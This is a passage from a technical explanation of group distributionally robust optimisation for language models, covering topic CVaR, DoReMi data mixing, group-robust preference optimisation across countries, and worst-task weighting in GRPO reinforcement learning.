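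Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, so researchers subtract the loss of a *reference model* instead. A reference model with losses of 4.3 on news and 3.3 on reviews gives differences of −0.2 and 0.3. These are still 0.5 apart, so the weights are the same as before. The reference model's loss can be above the lowest possible loss without changing the weights, as long as it is above by the same amount in every group. If the reference model had learned news perfectly and reviews badly, with losses of 4.0 and 3.8, the differences would be 0.1 and −0.2, and the weight would go back to news.

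### Topics as groups

Oren and colleagues proposed this correction along with their topic-based version of DRO. Their ideal loss for a topic is the model's average loss minus the topic's entropy, which is the lowest average loss any model could have on it. This equals the KL divergence between the topic's text and the model's predictions. They estimated each topic's entropy with a *bigram model*, which predicts a word from the one before it. Bigram models predict badly, but this is harmless if their loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by the same amount on every topic.

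Oren and colleagues trained a model only on Yelp reviews, and it had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. (*Perplexity* is e to the power of the average loss. A value of 32 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words.) They then kept the 500,000 review sentences and added 4.5 million sentences of news. Ordinary training on this mixture gave a perplexity of 43 on reviews, although the mixture contained just as many review sentences.

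The method, topic CVaR, sorted the sentences into ten topics without using labels for which collection each came from. It reduced perplexity by 5.5 points, half of the increase caused by adding news, and did nearly as well as a version that used the two collections as groups. On TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data, it reduced perplexity by 4 points.

Both parts of the method were necessary. Without topics, the worst fifth of the data could consist of garbled sentences, and perplexity on reviews rose above 80, far worse than with ordinary training. Without the bigram correction, training focused almost entirely on news, as in the example above, and the model lost much of its advantage on reviews. Even with both parts, the method gave higher losses than ordinary training on common news sentences.

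### DoReMi

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose training data for a much larger model. Developers often set the proportions of the domains by intuition, or by training many models and comparing them on chosen tasks. DoReMi replaces this with three steps:

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on a default mixture of domains.
2. Train a second small model, the *proxy*, with group DRO. Each domain's loss is the proxy's excess over the reference model, and the domain weights follow the exponential update.
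3. Average the domain weights over all the steps of the proxy's training. Then train the large model in the ordinary way on data drawn in these proportions.

Group DRO thus serves only to find good fixed weights for ordinary training, and weights found with a small model may not suit a large one.

The group DRO update requires nonnegative losses, so Xie and colleagues set any negative excess loss to zero for each token. This can overstate the proxy model's average excess loss. If the proxy's loss is higher than the reference model's by 1 on one token and lower by 1 on the next, the average excess is zero before clipping and 0.5 after. A domain where the two models' losses often differ on individual tokens can therefore gain weight even if their average losses are equal.

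The main experiment used The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 domains. The small models had 280 million parameters and the large one had 8 billion. Finding the weights took 8% of the computation needed to train the large model. The weight of Pile-CC, a varied collection of web pages, rose from 11.2% of the data to 60.6%, while that of scientific papers from ArXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%.

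The model trained on the new mixture averaged 6.5 points higher accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks than the model trained on the default mixture. It matched that model's accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Perplexity fell in all 22 domains, even those that had lost most of their data. Xie and colleagues suggest that the most predictable domains need few examples, that the least predictable ones offer little to learn, and that extra data from the domains in between improves the model in every domain.

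They also varied the size of the proxy. The table gives the average loss per token of the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Source of the mixture | Worst domain | Average over domains |
|---|---|---|
| Default weights | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| Proxy with 70 million parameters | 1.63 | 1.53 |
| Proxy with 150 million | 1.56 | 1.52 |
| Proxy with 280 million | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| Proxy with 1 billion | 1.58 | 1.54 |

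The main results come from the best of the four sizes, which lowered the average loss by 0.24. The other three lowered it by only 0.10 to 0.12. Every size still beat the default weights in all 22 domains, so it is more certain that DoReMi helps than how much it helps. At 280 million parameters, the average improved almost as much as the worst domain did, so DoReMi seems to have found a generally better mixture rather than only protecting one neglected domain.

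The billion-parameter proxy produced different weights, favouring another collection of web text over Pile-CC. It was a worse language model than an ordinarily trained one in all 22 domains. Its losses were far from zero, so the usual explanation for group DRO's failures in large networks does not apply. Xie and colleagues suspect the cause is that the proxy's losses are multiplied by the weights, whereas the large model's training uses the weights to set how often it sees each domain.

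Subtracting the reference loss improved accuracy. It was lower when they used only the proxy's loss, which favours the hardest domains, or only the reference model's loss, to favour the easiest, than when they used the difference between the two.

On a second collection, the one behind Google's GLaM model, a single round of DoReMi did no better than equal weights. A second round, with a reference model trained on the weights from the first, matched weights that developers had tuned on the test tasks themselves. (Xie and colleagues suggest that the smaller effect is due to the collection having only eight domains. Their table lists six, whose weights already add up to 100%.)

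### Other ways to choose the mixture

Researchers have since tried to find good mixtures without group DRO. *Data Mixing Agent* (2025) describes several approaches. One trains many small models on different mixtures, fits a regression that predicts their scores, and picks the mixture with the best predicted score. Another adjusts the mixture during training, adding data from domains whose loss is falling slowly. A third defines domains by topic and format instead of source. This addresses a weakness of DoReMi, because dividing The Pile by source is very coarse.

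The regression approach can take much less compute than DoReMi. *GEM* (2026) compares DoReMi with RegMix, a regression method for which it trains 256 models, each with 1 million parameters and on 1 billion tokens. Measured by parameters times tokens, these models together took less than 1% of the compute used for DoReMi's two small models in the experiment on The Pile.

Both approaches assume that a mixture that is good for a small model is also good for a large one, as the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) points out. DoReMi's results with different proxies give some reason to doubt this. For example, it did worse with a proxy of 70 million parameters than with one of 280 million. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) tests DoReMi and other methods with a proxy of 1 million parameters and a final model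 of 1 billion, so its comparison may understate what DoReMi can do.

### Populations of annotators as groups

After pretraining, developers often train a language model on human preferences. An annotator chooses the better of two answers to a prompt. If most annotators come from one population, the model mainly learns that population's preferences. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead train the model to improve on the population whose preferences it fits worst.

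They start from *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the model on the comparisons without first building a separate model of what people like. For group g, the loss is

$$L_g(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ln\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^+\mid x_i)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right]\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, π₀ is the same probability before this training, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β is a constant. The robust version minimises the largest L_g with nearly the same exponential update as group DRO. The prompt also includes the annotator's group, so the model needs this information even after training, whereas a classifier trained with group DRO does not.

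Before training, both ratios are 1, so every group starts with a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. But the lowest possible loss can differ between groups. If one group's members are evenly split on every comparison, no model can get the group's loss below 0.69. The method does not correct for this, so it may keep giving the group weight that cannot lower its loss.

Ramesh and colleagues first tested the robust method on artificial data with two groups, where it had a lower worst-group loss than both ordinary training and weighting by group size. Its advantage over size weighting was smaller when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, size weighting was the same as ordinary training.

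They then trained Gemma-2B, a small public language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, records what share of people in each country chose each option. Here they used IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss. Over five runs, the robust version of IPO had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-off country than the ordinary one, and its losses varied less between countries. The main results appear only as charts, so the exact size of the gain is hard to state.

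The weight shifted to the second and fifth groups, on which the model was worst at the start. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most questions (712) and China the fewest (309), so giving smaller groups more weight would have wrongly favoured China over Japan.

The experiment is less informative about disagreement within a country. The preferred answer was always the most popular option, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the others. A country split 51 to 49 therefore gives the same preferred answer as one split 95 to 5. The model learns each country's most common opinion, and minorities have no influence on it.

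*Reward models*, which score answers to guide further training, can also use a robust objective. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trains one for the worst case among all distributions within a fixed distance of the preference data. This method needs no groups, but like other methods that use divergence balls, it can give extra weight to mislabelled examples.

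### Tasks as groups in reinforcement learning

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues abbreviate their method to GRPO. The same letters more often stand for *group relative policy optimisation*, an unrelated method of reinforcement learning, and from here on GRPO has only this second meaning. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a prompt and receives a reward for each. The "group" is this set of answers, not a subset of the data. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

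$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If one of four answers is right and gets a reward of 1, while the other three get −1, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, combined GRPO with worst-group training, using reasoning tasks such as number puzzles and logic puzzles as the groups. They found three obstacles:

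- The GRPO loss does not measure how well the model does. It can be zero both for a task on which the model always fails and for one it has mastered, so they compute the task weights from the rewards instead.
- Tasks differ in how many prompts teach the model anything. If two tasks supply 100 prompts each, but 80 from the first and 20 from the second have only zero advantages, the first task provides just 20% of the useful prompts. Their sampler restores the intended proportions.
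- When only the worst task counted, its weight rose to nearly 1 and the model almost ignored one of the other tasks. They therefore also take into account how fast each task is improving.

In experiments with three and nine tasks, accuracy on the worst task was 16 to 28 points higher than with standard GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that already replaces prompts with zero advantages. The comparison with DAPO is probably the better measure of what the task weights add.

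The example with news and reviews shows a drawback of the improvement signal. When two tasks have the same reward, the signal gives more weight to the one that has stopped improving. This makes sense if the model has neglected that task, but not if the model has already reached its limit on it. A reference model could help distinguish these cases.

### Groups from the model's own failures

The tasks in *Multi-Task GRPO* are known in advance. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead infers the groups during training, from how often the model solves each problem. The method tracks *pass@8*, the share of recent attempts in which at least one of eight answers was right, and sorts the problems into ten bins by this value. Like JTT, it uses the model's errors to form groups, but it keeps updating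 them, so a problem moves to another bin as the model gets better at it.

They tested two ways of using the bins. The first gives more weight to problems from bins with a high average loss. The second keeps the weights equal but varies how many answers the model writes to each problem by bin, with an average of four. They proved that, under a simplified model of the training noise, the second method has the least noise when the number of answers per problem is proportional to the square root of the bin's variance. For example, if two equally common bins have variances of 9 and 1, each problem in the first bin should get six answers and each problem in the second should get two.

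Three sizes of Qwen3 were trained on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table shows the pass@8 scores, in per cent, at each run's best checkpoint.

| Model size | GRPO | More weight on some bins | More answers for some bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.74 | 55.68 | 56.14 |
| 4 billion | 56.31 | 63.70 | 62.27 |
| 8 billion | 62.04 | 67.60 | 67.75 |

The gains are between 5 and 7.4 points, which the paper gives as relative increases of 9% to 13%. These are gains in overall scores, which do not show whether the hardest problems benefited most. The second method does about as well without any worst-group weighting, so the benefit may come from spending less effort on problems the model can already solve.

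The first method also probably does not train on the worst group in the usual sense. It computes the weights from the GRPO loss, which Ramesh, Ji and colleagues consider unreliable for this purpose. The advantages for each prompt add up to zero, so the main part of this loss is zero for every prompt until the model has been updated after writing its answers, no matter how many of them were right. In practice, much of the weight went to bins 6 to 8, whose problems the model could often solve within eight attempts, rather than to problems it never solved. Panaganti and colleagues present this as a benefit, because a model learns little from problems far beyond its ability.

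They measured worst-group accuracy only in a small separate study on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems. With a single answer per problem, it was 33.9% for GRPO, 37.7% for a simpler version of group DRO and 39.6% for their own version.
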